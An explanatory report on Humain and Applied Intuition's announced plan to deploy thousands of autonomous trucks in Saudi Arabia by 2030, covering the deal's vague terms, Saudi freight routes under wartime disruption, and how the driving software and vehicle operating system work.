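# Humain and Applied Intuition's plan for thousands of self-driving trucks in Saudi Arabia

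## The announcement and the two companies

Humain and Applied Intuition plan to put thousands of self-driving trucks on Saudi freight roads by 2030. Humain is an artificial intelligence company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, and Applied Intuition is a Californian maker of software for vehicles. They announced the plan in Riyadh on 31 August 2026, the first day of the LEAP technology conference. A self-driving truck, which the industry mostly calls an autonomous truck, has software that can do the driving, whether or not a person is in the cab. Few of them work on public roads today. The United States has a few dozen on a limited set of routes, according to Al Majalla's *A bold road* (2026), a magazine feature on the Saudi plan.

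The trucks would carry goods between ports, industrial cities and distribution centres. After that, the partners want to look at robotaxis (self-driving taxis), port vehicles and mining machines. Humain calls all of this "physical AI", meaning AI that senses its surroundings and controls machines. The trucks are its first large project of that kind.

### The wording

*Building Physical AI at National Scale in Saudi Arabia* (2026), Applied Intuition's own account of the deal, states the target in one sentence, saying the partners will "deploy thousands of autonomous trucks throughout key logistics corridors by 2030". They say this would make the network the world's largest. Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN, Applied Intuition to deploy autonomous trucks across Saudi Arabia*, reported the target in the same terms for the business site Sharikat Mubasher. The companies were more careful about the later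 industries, which they said future phases "will explore".

Humain and Applied Intuition (2026) headed their joint press release "strategic collaboration". The phrase has no fixed legal meaning. Humain entered into another strategic collaboration at LEAP on the same day, with the industrial AI company BeyondAI (2026), and its work with the American chip maker AMD is also called one. The AMD deal at least has figures. It includes plans to invest up to $10 billion in AI infrastructure, Ismail reported, and a joint venture of AMD, Humain and the network equipment maker Cisco aims to install up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Humain and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also jointly plan to invest more than $5 billion. "Up to" and "plan" are noncommittal too, but outsiders can later compare the results with the figures.

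The companies have not announced a sum, an order or a customer for the trucks. A binding contract may exist, but they have not published one. Their chief executives spoke of aims. Equipment Finance News' *Saudi AI firm Humain, Applied Intuition partner on self-driving trucks* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, quotes Humain's Tareq Amin as saying "Our goal with Applied Intuition is to make this region the first" to run such trucks at scale. Qasar Younis of Applied Intuition said the company was starting with "the ambition to transform an entire country's freight network". It seems safest to treat the plan as a public statement of intent by two companies that have agreed to work together, one of them backed by the Saudi state.

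The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. That gives the companies either 40 or 52 months from the announcement. The extra year matters a great deal because the programme has to grow from almost nothing, and most of the trucks would arrive near the end. Al Majalla took the date to be the end of 2030 but described the time left as "less than four years", which fits only the beginning of 2030. Akhbaar24's *شاحنات ذاتية القيادة لنقل البضائع عبر مدن المملكة بحلول 2030* (2026) says instead that the companies would *start operating* thousands of trucks by 2030.

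Although the plan is for "autonomous" trucks, Applied Intuition did not commit to taking people out of the cab in its account of the plan, so headlines about "driverless trucks" go further than the companies did.

### Level 4, and who sits in the cab

A standard from the professional body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system drives without needing a human to take over, but only on set routes or under set conditions. A Level 5 system would have no such restriction, but no company sells one.

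A Level 4 system is approved to drive only on certain roads and within certain limits of speed, weather and other conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. These limits matter as much as the level itself. One Level 4 truck might be approved for a single motorway in clear daylight, and another for every trunk road in a country, at night and in blowing dust. Only the second would be much use for a national freight network. When conditions move outside the limits, the truck has to bring itself to a safe stop without relying on anyone in the cab.

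An automation level describes what a system is designed to do, not whether anyone is on board. Developers commonly test systems meant for Level 4 with a safety driver, who sits in the cab, watches the system and takes over when needed. They make the truck driverless, meaning that nobody is in the cab, only once they have enough evidence that it can operate alone.

Applied Intuition described its work in Japan as "running L4 trucking with Isuzu Motors", the truck maker. Al Majalla reported that these trucks run a 450-kilometre route with a safety driver on board, in a programme intended to reach Level 4. Both descriptions can be accurate if "L4" refers to the design goal, but the company's wording could mislead readers into thinking the trucks already operate with empty cabs. The Isuzu programme is the only Level 4 trucking work the company cited when it presented the Saudi plan.

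Most of the benefit to Saudi Arabia depends on whether the trucks run without safety drivers. Applied Intuition argues that self-driving trucks can keep goods moving around the clock because they do not stop at the end of a driver's shift. A truck with a safety driver still has to stop when the shift ends, unless a second person rides along or takes over at a depot. The case for the plan therefore assumes driverless trucks, but the published target, read literally, does not require them. Two thousand trucks with safety drivers on 31 December 2030 would meet it, and so would five thousand driverless trucks on 1 January of that year.

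### Humain

Humain's main business is data centres. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, established the company in May 2025 to carry out the kingdom's AI ambitions. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*, put the fund's size at $900 billion. The state oil company Aramco is also a backer, according to Equipment Finance News. Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. In early 2026, all the data centres in the country had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts, about a quarter of Humain's 2030 target.

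Humain also builds AI models. Arab Times' *Saudi-backed Humain rolls out Arabic-focused AI platform* (2025) reports that in August 2025 it launched Humain Chat, an Arabic conversational app that runs on its own language model, Allam. The company has invested in Luma AI, a video-generation startup, and made agreements with Nvidia, AWS, Adobe, Cisco and Elon Musk's xAI. Arab News' *LEAP opens with major AI projects as Humain unveils mega partnerships* (2026) quotes Amin on the opening day of LEAP, listing data centres, chips, models, voice software and access for developers as the areas the company had covered so far.

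Converge Digest's *Saudi Arabia Launches HUMAIN to Spearhead Global AI Infrastructure* listed physical AI, meaning AI for machines that move, among Humain's plans at its launch, using Nvidia's Omniverse simulation software. In November 2025 Humain and Nvidia extended their collaboration to what they called physical AI "giga-projects". But Humain has no known history as a haulier, truck buyer or fleet manager, and it is taking on a trucking programme while also looking for outside investors to share the cost of its data centres.

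### Applied Intuition

Applied Intuition, based in Sunnyvale, California, is nearly a decade old. It began by selling other companies simulation software, which recreates traffic, roads and sensor readings so that a car maker's engineers can test a driving system on a computer before they try it on a street. The software can produce artificial camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light), which lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like (CairoScene, *HUMAIN to Build World’s Largest Autonomous Trucking Network*, 2026).

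Applied Intuition has since expanded from simulation into software that runs in the vehicle itself. Sacra's investor research report, *Applied Intuition Shifts to Physical AI Platform*, explains that simulation alone is a narrow product, while a company that also supplies operating systems, driving software and regular updates can sign larger contracts and sell to mines, navies and truck makers as well as car companies. Sacra put revenue at $830 million a year, double the figure of a year earlier. A 2025 funding round valued the company at $15 billion and included the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign fund, so Applied Intuition had Gulf state backing before the Saudi deal.

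The Saudi plan centers on two Applied Intuition products. The Self-Driving System (SDS) is to drive the trucks, and Vehicle OS is an operating system for a vehicle's computers and functions. SDS is the newer part of the business. The company launched it in 2025 for passenger cars, then extended it to trucks, mines and building sites. It had been on the market for well under two years when Younis said the company had spent "nearly a decade" on the technology, a figure that is true of the company and its tools.

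Applied Intuition also sells autonomy software below Level 4. Its March press release, *Advancing Autonomy* (2026), describes software for highway driving that runs on Nvidia computers at "Level 2+", an industry label for advanced driver assistance in which the human remains responsible. This is far easier to get right than a driverless forty-tonne truck.

Applied Intuition has experience in the truck industry. It and Traton have announced a software platform, Traton One OS, for the Traton group's four brands: Scania, MAN, International and Volkswagen Truck & Bus. Komatsu, the Japanese maker of mining machines, uses Vehicle OS along with Applied Intuition's haulage and collision-avoidance systems. Applied Intuition cited its work with Komatsu as preparation for Saudi heat and dust. It did not connect Traton with the Saudi plan, and neither Isuzu nor Komatsu has a stated role in it.

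### Who brings what

Applied Intuition supplies the driving system, the vehicle operating system and the simulation tools. It has opened an office in Riyadh as part of the deal and is hiring a team there to adapt the technology and help run the trucks.

Humain's contribution is much less clear. CairoScene described it as "sovereign AI infrastructure", meaning data centres and computing power inside the kingdom. Al Majalla wrote that Humain would help take the project from trials to a large working network, which describes a goal more than what Humain would provide. Computing power would be useful, since driving systems improve through training and simulation on data from the road. But when Applied Intuition described that process, it said the data goes back to its own simulation and development infrastructure, and it did not mention Humain's data centres.

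Humain's main contribution may be access. Because it belongs to PIF, it can approach ministries, ports and state-owned industrial firms in a way that a foreign software supplier cannot. The arrangement also fits Humain's general policy towards partners. Amin has said that its planned venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or establish a workforce in the country, as Hancock reported. Applied Intuition is now establishing such a workforce, although the two companies have not announced any investment by Humain in Applied Intuition.

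### From San Francisco to Echelon

The Saudi government wanted self-driving freight well before Humain existed. By 2023 the Transport General Authority (TGA), which regulates land transport, aimed to make 25% of goods vehicles self-driving by 2030, according to the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous mobility* (2023). Saudi Arabia has roughly half a million trucks on its roads, so that would be around 125,000. The Humain plan is modest by comparison, as 5,000 trucks would be 1% of the total.

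The first public contact between the Saudi side and Applied Intuition came in October 2025, when Abdullah Alswaha, the minister of communications and information technology, met Younis in San Francisco during an official visit to the United States. According to MCIT's *Minister of Communications Holds Meeting with Applied Intuition* (2025), they discussed simulation and testing for self-driving vehicles, which was Applied Intuition's original business. The ministry did not mention trucks. Within the following ten months, the talks expanded from test software to a national fleet, but neither side has described how.

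In the meantime, Humain made a separate agreement about self-driving vehicles, joining Nvidia's robotaxi programme at the start of June 2026 (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN expands Saudi AI ambitions with NVIDIA Robotaxi partnership*). Under the deal, Humain leads the entry into the Middle East of Drive Hyperion, Nvidia's package of in-car computers, sensors and safety software for car makers and taxi operators. The companies call the package "Level 4-ready", which means that a developer can build a Level 4 vehicle on it. It doesn't mean that anyone has finished one or has permission to run it. GDN Online's report gives no number of taxis. Its firm numbers are all for computing: data centres of up to 500 megawatts, several hundred thousand Nvidia processors over five years, and a first supercomputer with 18,000 of them, already under way, for uses that include training and checking self-driving vehicles.

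It is unclear how this fits with the truck plan. Both agreements include robotaxis, and Nvidia and Applied Intuition each have their own driving software. The two suppliers need not compete here, because Applied Intuition already writes software for Nvidia's computers. Its system could in principle run on Nvidia hardware in a Saudi truck, though the companies have not said that it will.

LEAP followed on 31 August. Two days later the news service Arabian Gulf Business Insight (AGBI) ran the headline "Humain's autonomous trucks 'on Saudi roads within a year'", which is listed among the press coverage on Applied Intuition's *News & Insights* page. This is the closest the plan has to an early milestone, and the deadline would be September 2027 at the latest. A few trucks with safety drivers on one stretch of highway would be enough to meet it, and "on Saudi roads" could cover testing as well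 as paid freight.

Later in September, Applied Intuition took on a second Saudi partner, Echelon, a Riyadh company that helps foreign technology firms sell and install their products in the kingdom. TradeArabia's *Echelon, Applied Intuition join forces to scale physical AI across Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the arrangement a "business development partnership". Echelon is to find customers for the technology. It will also place engineers with those customers and adapt the software to local needs, according to CairoScene's *Echelon & Applied Intuition Partner on Physical AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The two companies also hope to make the country a research hub for self-driving freight.

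Their list of industries covers robotaxis, ports, mines, manufacturing, farming, construction and trucking. The Humain plan lists nearly the same industries, including trucking. Either Humain has no exclusive claim on Applied Intuition's technology in Saudi Arabia, or Echelon is to work as a local agent under the Humain programme. CairoScene's report on the Echelon deal does not mention Humain, which makes the first explanation a little more likely.

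Echelon is no older than Humain. Prince Khalid Bin Bader Al Saud founded it in 2025, and in October 2026 it raised an undisclosed sum from the investment firms East40, RAED Ventures and Avra, the American investor Ben Horowitz and others, according to Wamda's *Saudi AI startup Echelon secures backing from East40, RAED Ventures and Avra* (2026). At that point, Echelon was still planning to launch Frontier, an engineering arm that is to work inside customers' organisations, and an institute to train Saudi engineers, both by the end of the year. Much of the local help that Echelon offers Applied Intuition therefore did not yet exist when the two signed.

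### What remains undisclosed

Al Majalla set out what the companies left out of the announcement, and the list covers most of what a bank, a haulier or a regulator would ask about first:

- The value of the investment, and who is paying.
- The exact number of trucks. "Thousands" could be two thousand or nine.
- The truck maker. This has to come early, because steering, brakes and power supply all need backups before a truck can run without a driver, and the manufacturer normally has to build those in.
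- The first routes.
- A yearly schedule. Without one, nobody outside the two companies will be able to tell in 2028 whether the plan is late.
- Who will own the trucks. Haulage firms might buy them, or pay for the software as a kind of electronic driver, or Humain and its partners might run a fleet of their own and sell transport.

CairoScene noted that the companies also had not disclosed the fleet operators or launch dates. Some of these omissions are ordinary, since companies often announce a partnership before choosing suppliers and have commercial reasons to keep prices private. The failure to say who will own the trucks is harder to excuse, because ownership determines who bears the loss if they stand idle.

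As far as outsiders can judge, the plan stands where it did on 31 August, with still no publicly named truck model, route, customer or permit. Applied Intuition's *News & Insights* entries from 6 October to 17 November 2026 cover Honda, Nissan, the US Navy, the design of a Jeep and a self-driving crop sprayer, but not Saudi Arabia. The lack of news is weak evidence of a problem, because a team busy mapping roads and negotiating with a regulator would have little to announce.

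Applied Intuition wrote in the announcement that the Riyadh office "opens with trucks already on the ground". The company did not give their number or make, or say whether they were driving on public roads, collecting data for maps, or parked in a yard. Its news page has two pictures of trucks in Humain colours, one on a city highway and the other, a black one, on a cable-stayed bridge. One caption describes the truck as autonomous, but neither gives a place or date or indicates whether the software or a person was driving.

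## Saudi freight and the routes the trucks would serve

Humain and Applied Intuition have not named any routes. Only a few are likely for a large fleet, because Saudi Arabia has ports on two coasts and one very large inland market, Riyadh, between them.

### Ports, cities and roads

Saudi Arabia's main container port on the Gulf is King Abdulaziz Port in Dammam, and the industrial ports of Jubail and Ras Al-Khair are farther north. Jeddah Islamic Port is the largest on the Red Sea. King Abdullah Port is about 100 kilometres north of Jeddah, Yanbu is the main oil port on that coast, and Jazan is close to the border with Yemen. Saudi ports handled 331 million tonnes of cargo in 2024, according to Argaam's *Cargo handled by Saudi ports hits 331M tons in 2024*, which used data from the General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT).

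The Riyadh region has 6,763 of the country's 12,200 licensed commercial warehouses, Saudi Gazette reported. It also has a dry port, an inland customs terminal that receives containers by train from Dammam.

Road 40 links Jeddah, Riyadh and Dammam, according to GASTAT's *Methodology and Quality Report for Road Transport Statistics* (2025). The drive is roughly 400 kilometres from Dammam to Riyadh and 950 from Riyadh to Jeddah, or about 1,350 across the whole country. Other long routes run from Riyadh to the land borders. Al-Batha, the crossing to the United Arab Emirates, is a little over 500 kilometres away, and Al-Haditha, on the Jordanian border, is well over 1,000.

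Trucks made about 42.1 million trips outside cities in the first nine months of 2026, 32% more than a year earlier, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *الاعتماد على النقل البري يصعد برحلات الشاحنات على طرق السعودية 32%* (2026). That is around 154,000 a day on a network of 73,000 kilometres. The roads authority monitors truck traffic with 344 roadside counters, so its estimate is probably more reliable for growth than for the exact number of trips.

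Trains carry little of this freight. They moved 15.6 million tonnes in 2024, Saudi Gazette reported. Bauxite and phosphates made up 64% of that, based on figures in SceneNow's *Train Passengers Soar 41% in Saudi Arabia to 42.7 Million in 2024*. No freight railway connects Riyadh with Jeddah, so overland freight between the two cities goes by truck.

There seems to be no official figure for rail's share. GASTAT's comparison by mode, published in the newspaper Okaz, covers sea, rail, air and the land border crossings, but not trucking within the country. A remark by the transport minister, Saleh Al-Jasser, allows a rough estimate. He said in December 2025 that rail freight would reach about 30 million tonnes that year and replace 1.5 to 2 million trucks, according to Saudi Gazette's *Al-Jasser* (2025), which works out at 15 to 20 tonnes per truck. If half of the truck trips in 2026 carried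 15 tonnes and the rest ran empty, trucks moved over 300 million tonnes in nine months. Trains moved perhaps 11 million, or 3 to 4% of the combined total. Rail's share would reach 10% only if the counters had recorded every truck journey about three times.

The minister's figure of 30 million tonnes looks too high, or measures something different. Rail freight grew only 3.6% in 2025, measured in tonne-kilometres (weight multiplied by distance), according to Akhbaar24's *ارتفاع ركاب القطارات داخل المدن إلى 145.4 مليونًا في 2025*. Akhbaar24's *نقل 38 مليون راكب وشحن 3.7 ملايين طن معادن وبضائع* reported that the railways carried 3.7 million tonnes in the second quarter of 2026. That is a rate of about 15 million tonnes a year.

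### Trucks and hauliers

Al Majalla's figures of half a million goods trucks and 18,000 licensed companies are close to the totals the TGA gave in March 2026, which were over 500,000 trucks and 18,500 companies, according to TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia readies 500,000-truck fleet for smooth GCC freight movement*. That averages about 27 trucks per company, so the typical Saudi haulier is far too small to buy hundreds of self-driving trucks.

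Registration data show slightly fewer trucks. *313 ألف مركبة تعمل بنشاط النقل الثقيل التجاري*, an article in the newspaper Al Watan (المهجري, 2026), reports that companies carrying freight for others had 313,032 heavy goods vehicles at the end of 2025. Another 99,461 vehicles carried their owners' own goods, individuals had 27,825 heavy trucks for non-commercial use, and rental firms had 17,290. The four groups add up to about 458,000.

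Two thousand self-driving trucks would be 0.4% of a fleet of 500,000, and five thousand would be 1%. They would mostly compete with heavy trucks that work for hire, and their shares of that group would be 0.6% and 1.6%. Their share of the work could be about twice as large if they were driverless and ran 20 hours a day, since conventional trucks run 8 to 10 hours a day, according to Al Majalla.

### The 25% target

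The TGA's target of making a quarter of goods vehicles self-driving by 2030 comes from its land transport strategy. Omaimah Bamasag, a deputy at the authority, described the target in the October 2023 World Economic Forum article but did not define "goods transport vehicles" or say what level of automation would count.

The size of the target varies by more than a factor of ten depending on how a goods vehicle is defined. GASTAT's vehicle register has two classes for carrying goods, one for hire and one for private use, which together had about 4.07 million vehicles at the end of 2025. Many of these must be pickups and vans. The transport ministry's *Light Freight Transport Regulation* also covers goods vehicles under 3,500 kilograms, so a literal reading of the target could include at least some of them.

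| What counts as a goods vehicle | Total | A quarter of the total | 2,000 trucks as a share of the target | 5,000 trucks as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks that work for hire | 313,000 | 78,000 | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| The TGA's truck fleet | 500,000 | 125,000 | 1.6% | 4% |
| Every vehicle registered to carry goods | 4.07 million | 1.02 million | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The middle row is the most natural reading, because the TGA uses 500,000. Even on the most generous reading, the Humain plan would meet only about a fifteenth of the target.

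The rest of the industry could not easily make up the difference either. Saudi Arabia imported 13,600 trucks, heavy and light, in the first quarter of 2026, down from 23,000 a year earlier, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *اكتفاء سوقي يهبط بواردات السعودية من الشاحنات 41 %* (2026). If imports continued at that rate from 2027 to the end of 2030, more than half of them would have to be self-driving for the total to reach 125,000. The average declared value was only about 110,000 riyals ($29,000), which suggests that many of the trucks were light or second-hand.

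Al Majalla describes the target more loosely, as "equipping" a quarter of freight vehicles with autonomous-driving technologies. Ordinary driver assistance, such as software that keeps a truck in its lane, might count under that wording. The government seems unlikely to get near 25% by 2030 without counting trucks with such features.

### How the war moved the freight

The US-Israeli war with Iran began in late February 2026 and all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only way into the Gulf by sea. The Saudi ports of Dammam and Jubail are inside the Gulf. In March the government launched a logistics corridors programme to bring Saudi and neighbouring states' containers in through the Red Sea instead. TradeArabia reported that the transport minister put the capacity of the Red Sea ports at over 17 million containers a year.

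This made the truck journeys much longer. A container for Riyadh that once came 400 kilometres from Dammam now came 950 from Jeddah, and one for Kuwait or Bahrain had to cross the whole country. In the first 25 days of March, 88,109 trucks left Saudi Arabia for other Gulf states, nearly half of them through Al-Batha, according to Arab News' *Saudi land ports record 88k truck movements to GCC in 25 days* (2026). The government raised the permitted working life of a truck to 22 years to keep enough vehicles on the road, but this also slows the replacement of old trucks.

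Hauliers across the region ran short of trucks and drivers, according to Bourse & Bazaar Foundation's *As Maritime Trade Struggles, Trucking Is Transforming the Middle East* (2026). The state-controlled mining company Maaden still expanded its truck fleet from 600 to 3,500 early in the war to get fertiliser to the Red Sea. It added 2,900 conventional trucks within months, about as many as the Humain plan might put on the road in four years.

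The bottleneck was sometimes the port rather than driving time. In early July, trucks queued for about 5 kilometres outside Jeddah's port and some waited three days to get in, according to 愛傳媒's *荷姆兹斷航未解 沙烏地阿拉伯陸路替代運輸線大堵* (2026). The storage yards were 90% full. The shipping line Hapag-Lloyd suspended its overland service from Jeddah to the upper Gulf. Driverless trucks would have stood in the same queue, but no drivers would have had to wait with them.

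A June agreement to end the war soon broke down, and Iran resumed its attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz (Saul, Stewart and Ali, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*, 2026). The Red Sea also became dangerous. In July the Houthis, an Iran-aligned group that controls much of western Yemen, declared a blockade of Saudi-linked ships. On 24 August they said they had attacked a vessel off Yanbu, and a British maritime agency reported that a projectile had hit a tanker there (MarineLink, *Houthis Attacked Vessel Offshore Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Humain announced its truck plan a week later. Bloomberg's report, carried by Equipment Finance News, connected the deal with PIF's push into logistics as the war disrupted trade routes.

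In November the Houthis claimed to have hit the ports of Jeddah and Jazan, according to Al-Monitor's *Houthis say hit two Saudi ports in response to coalition strikes* (2026). On 29 November they claimed another attack on Jeddah and urged shipping companies to leave Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Claim Attacks on Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Port, Gas Facilities* (2026). Saudi authorities had not confirmed the 29 November attack by the next day.

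Hormuz has not reopened to normal traffic either. In early December, visible crossings were at 6% of the pre-war average of about 138 ships a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). That would be about eight ships a day. The real number is higher because some tankers switch off the transponders that broadcast their position, as Tan (2026) reported in September in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*.

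With both coasts under threat, some trade has moved to roads that avoid them. Trucks now use a desert route to Oman, whose main ports lie outside the strait, and Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are developing a land corridor to the north, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, Türkiye Strengthen Supply Chains with Land Corridor Bypassing Maritime Chokepoints* (2026).

All this strengthens the case for more trucking capacity, but it makes planning for self-driving trucks harder. A haulier can send a human driver to Jeddah instead of Dammam the next morning, while extending a Level 4 truck's operating limits to a new road takes preparation and approval. Applied Intuition could prepare its system for the wartime traffic from Jeddah, only for much of the cargo to move back to Dammam if Hormuz reopens in 2028. Routes that end in Riyadh look like the safest choice, since the city needs supplies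 whichever coast they arrive on.

### Which routes would suit self-driving trucks

The ideal route is long enough that a human driver would have to stop and rest, and busy enough to repay the cost of preparing it. It has few places where other vehicles cross the truck's path, and trucks can carry loads in both directions. No Saudi route clearly meets all four conditions.

The Riyadh–Jeddah route would gain the most from self-driving trucks. At 80 kilometres an hour the trip takes about 12 hours, too long for one driver in an ordinary shift, and no freight trains run between the two cities. The likely weakness is a shortage of return loads. Riyadh receives a lot of imported goods, and many containers probably go back to the port empty. Exports such as Maaden's fertiliser travel west, but bulk cargo generally needs a different trailer from the one that brought a container east.

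Riyadh–Dammam would be an easier route to start with, because it is shorter and a stranded truck would be closer to help. But a human can drive it in about five hours, so removing the driver saves less time. Trains also compete for the containers. The railways carried 47,000 standard containers nationwide in the second quarter of 2026, enough to fill around 260 trucks a day at two containers each. The war has reduced port traffic on this route, at least for now.

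Riyadh–Al-Batha has the best evidence of two-way trade. In 2025 the Al-Batha crossing handled 27.9% of the 14.3 million tonnes that left Saudi Arabia through its land ports and 31.9% of the 12.5 million that came in, according to Okaz's *70.7 مليون راكب عبر المنافذ البرية في 2025* (2026). That is almost exactly 4 million tonnes in each direction. Not all of this freight starts or ends in Riyadh. A self-driving truck would need permission from the Emirates to cross the border, but a human driver could instead pick up its trailer at a yard on the Saudi side.

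The road to Oman through the Empty Quarter is long, but only 6,475 trucks used its border crossing over 25 days in March, about 260 a day. That is little traffic for a road that is also remote, hot and sandy.

Junctions are harder to judge from a map. GASTAT calls a road a "highway" only if its junctions are separate from the main lanes. On what it calls a dual carriageway, other vehicles can cross or turn at the same level, so a loaded truck may have to brake hard. A road's number shows which places it connects but doesn't show what kind of junctions it has, so Applied Intuition would have to check even Road 40 stretch by stretch.

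One corridor would probably not have enough freight for the whole fleet. If 2,000 trucks worked between Riyadh and Jeddah and each completed a round trip every two days, with half of that time for loading, fuel and repairs, they would need 1,000 loads a day in each direction from customers willing to use them. That is about 60% of the number of trucks that left Saudi Arabia each day in March 2026 through Al-Batha, the busiest crossing to the Gulf states, which was about 1,650. Five thousand trucks would need 2,500 loads a day each way.

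## How the self-driving system drives a truck

Any of these routes would need software that can drive a loaded truck for hours in ordinary traffic, which is the job of Applied Intuition's Self-Driving System (SDS). The company has published a fair amount about SDS for cars and mining trucks, but much less about the version for highway trucks. The trucking answers in *Vehicle OS*, its product Q&A page, would fit almost any self-driving truck, so outsiders have to infer some of the steps from general industry practice.

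### One decision at 80 kilometres an hour

Suppose a loaded truck is travelling at 80 km/h and a pickup has broken down in its lane, 200 metres ahead. The system has to detect the pickup, work out that it is standing still, choose between braking and changing lanes, and then carry out the choice.

The system first collects data from its cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record colours, signs and brake lights. Lidar measures the distance to each point its laser pulses hit. Radar measures distance with radio waves, and also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in the echo's frequency. If a pickup ahead is getting closer at 80 km/h, the truck's own speed, the pickup must be stationary.

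Applied Intuition uses different mixes of these sensors on different machines. Its mining trucks rely mainly on lidar, according to the company's *How Do Autonomous Haul Trucks ‘See’?* (2026). Cameras help the software tell a person from a rock and can detect dark materials that absorb the lidar's laser light. The trucks also carry radar, but in June 2026 the company had not finished the software that merges radar readings with those from the other sensors. SDS for cars relies mostly on cameras. Applied Intuition (2025) wrote when it launched the system that it can use from one forward camera to 11 around the vehicle, with optional radar, and with lidar added for Level 3 and above. The company mentions an upgraded set of sensors for the Isuzu trucks in Japan but does not list them.

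The system also needs the truck's exact position. The mining trucks use satellite positioning, wheel sensors and a unit that measures acceleration and rotation hundreds of times a second. Developers of self-driving trucks commonly add a high-definition map, which records lanes and kerbs to within centimetres. SDS for cars does not need one, but Applied Intuition has not said whether the truck version does. If it does not, opening a new Saudi route would take less preparation.

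The software then predicts what everything nearby will do over the next few seconds, such as whether a car in the next lane will leave a gap or whether someone is about to step out of the pickup. Every self-driving system has to do this in some form, but Applied Intuition has published little about how SDS does it for a truck.

Applied Intuition has explained more about planning, at least for mines. Its mining software compares thousands of possible paths. It uses formulas learned from data to score each one for safety, progress and whether the vehicle could physically follow it. On the highway, the paths would include a gentle stop, a hard stop and several ways of changing lanes.

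Stopping is only an option if there is enough room. During the delay *t* before the brakes act, a truck at speed *v* covers a distance of *vt*. If it then slows at a steady rate *a*, it takes *v/a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, and covers another *v*²/2*a*. The total stopping distance is therefore:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 80 km/h, *v* is 22.2 metres per second. With a delay of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², the truck travels 11 metres before the brakes act and 62 metres afterwards, a total of about 73 metres. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would need 95 metres. On a slippery road that allowed braking at only 2 m/s², the self-driving system would need about 135 metres. Speed matters more than reaction time because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 100 km/h, the system's stopping distance rises from 73 metres to 110 with braking at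 4 m/s².

Once the software has chosen a path, self-driving systems generally use controllers to turn it into steering angles and brake pressures. The controllers compare the truck's movement with the plan many times a second and correct the difference.

Older systems run these steps as separate programs with many hand-written rules. SDS for cars uses one neural network for all the steps, an approach called "end-to-end", and Applied Intuition says the newest Isuzu trucks also have an end-to-end model. Such a network can learn from examples of situations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but engineers find it harder to work out why it made a mistake. To help with this, Applied Intuition has the network output intermediate results, such as the objects it has detected. If the truck hit the pickup, engineers could check whether the network had detected it, but if it had, they might still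 not know why the truck failed to brake.

Applied Intuition criticises other mining systems for stopping whenever they are unsure, and designed SDS to plan a way round obstacles instead. The company aims to solve 99% of the scenarios its machines meet and to have set procedures for the rest. It does not define a scenario, so the figure is not enough to calculate a failure rate. Needless stops waste time in a quarry but are far more serious in the fast lane of a highway, where a stopped truck is a danger.

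### Vehicle OS

SDS determines what the truck should do, and Vehicle OS sends the commands to its hardware. A modern vehicle has many small computers for its brakes, steering, lights and doors. Applied Intuition's *Vehicle OS* recruitment page describes a central computer that sends commands to "zonal" computers, each of which controls a group of these devices and reports back readings and faults. Vehicle OS also runs diagnostics and installs over-the-air updates.

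A command to brake for the pickup would pass through this chain, and every tenth of a second of delay would add 2.2 metres to the stopping distance. The central computer may also be running the navigation and the music, so Vehicle OS has to stop those programs from delaying or corrupting the critical ones. The company lists this among its current engineering challenges.

Another is the variety of hardware. One of Applied Intuition's engineering managers calls the differences between manufacturers' chips, boards and other components "immense". The company would have to adapt Vehicle OS to whichever truck the partners choose. It has also offered its own central and zonal computers, according to its *Vehicle software platform*, but the truck maker would have to design them into the vehicle.

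### Why a truck is harder than a car

Isuzu's slides for a Japanese government study group compare a heavy truck with a car:

| | Car (1.5 tonnes) | Empty truck (10 tonnes) | Loaded truck (25 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4–5 m | up to 12 m | up to 12 m |
| Spare room in the lane, each side | 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Time from 0 to 80 km/h | 7 s | 23 s | 42 s |
| Braking distance from 80 km/h | 24 m | 35 m | 45 m |

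To stop in 45 metres, a loaded truck would have to brake at about 5.5 m/s², harder than the 4 m/s² assumed above, so the figure probably describes an emergency stop on a good road. Half a second of delay before braking would bring the total to 56 metres.

As the two truck columns show, the same vehicle brakes and accelerates quite differently on the way out and on the way back because its load changes, so the software needs to know the load or estimate it. A loaded truck that has stopped on the shoulder needs around half a kilometre to get back to 80 km/h, so it needs a long gap in the traffic to merge.

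Isuzu's dimensions suggest a rigid truck, with the cargo body fixed to the chassis. Containers from Saudi ports would more likely travel on semi-trailers, which pivot behind a separate tractor unit. A trailer cuts inside the tractor's path on bends and can swing out sideways under hard braking. Sensors on the sides of the cab can detect objects alongside the trailer, but the trailer hides the area directly behind it unless it has sensors too. Hauliers swap trailers often, so each trailer would need its own.

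The truck maker also has to build in backups for parts that can fail. If the power steering fails in an ordinary truck, the driver can usually still steer it to the side of the road by hand. With nobody in the cab, a second steering motor has to do that and keep working until the truck has stopped safely. Isuzu and Gatik, an American company that runs self-driving delivery trucks, are designing a new chassis suited to self-driving, with mass production due to start in 2027, Automotive Fleet reported. Isuzu still lists such backups among the problems it has to solve for its self-driving buses.

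### Learning from recorded driving

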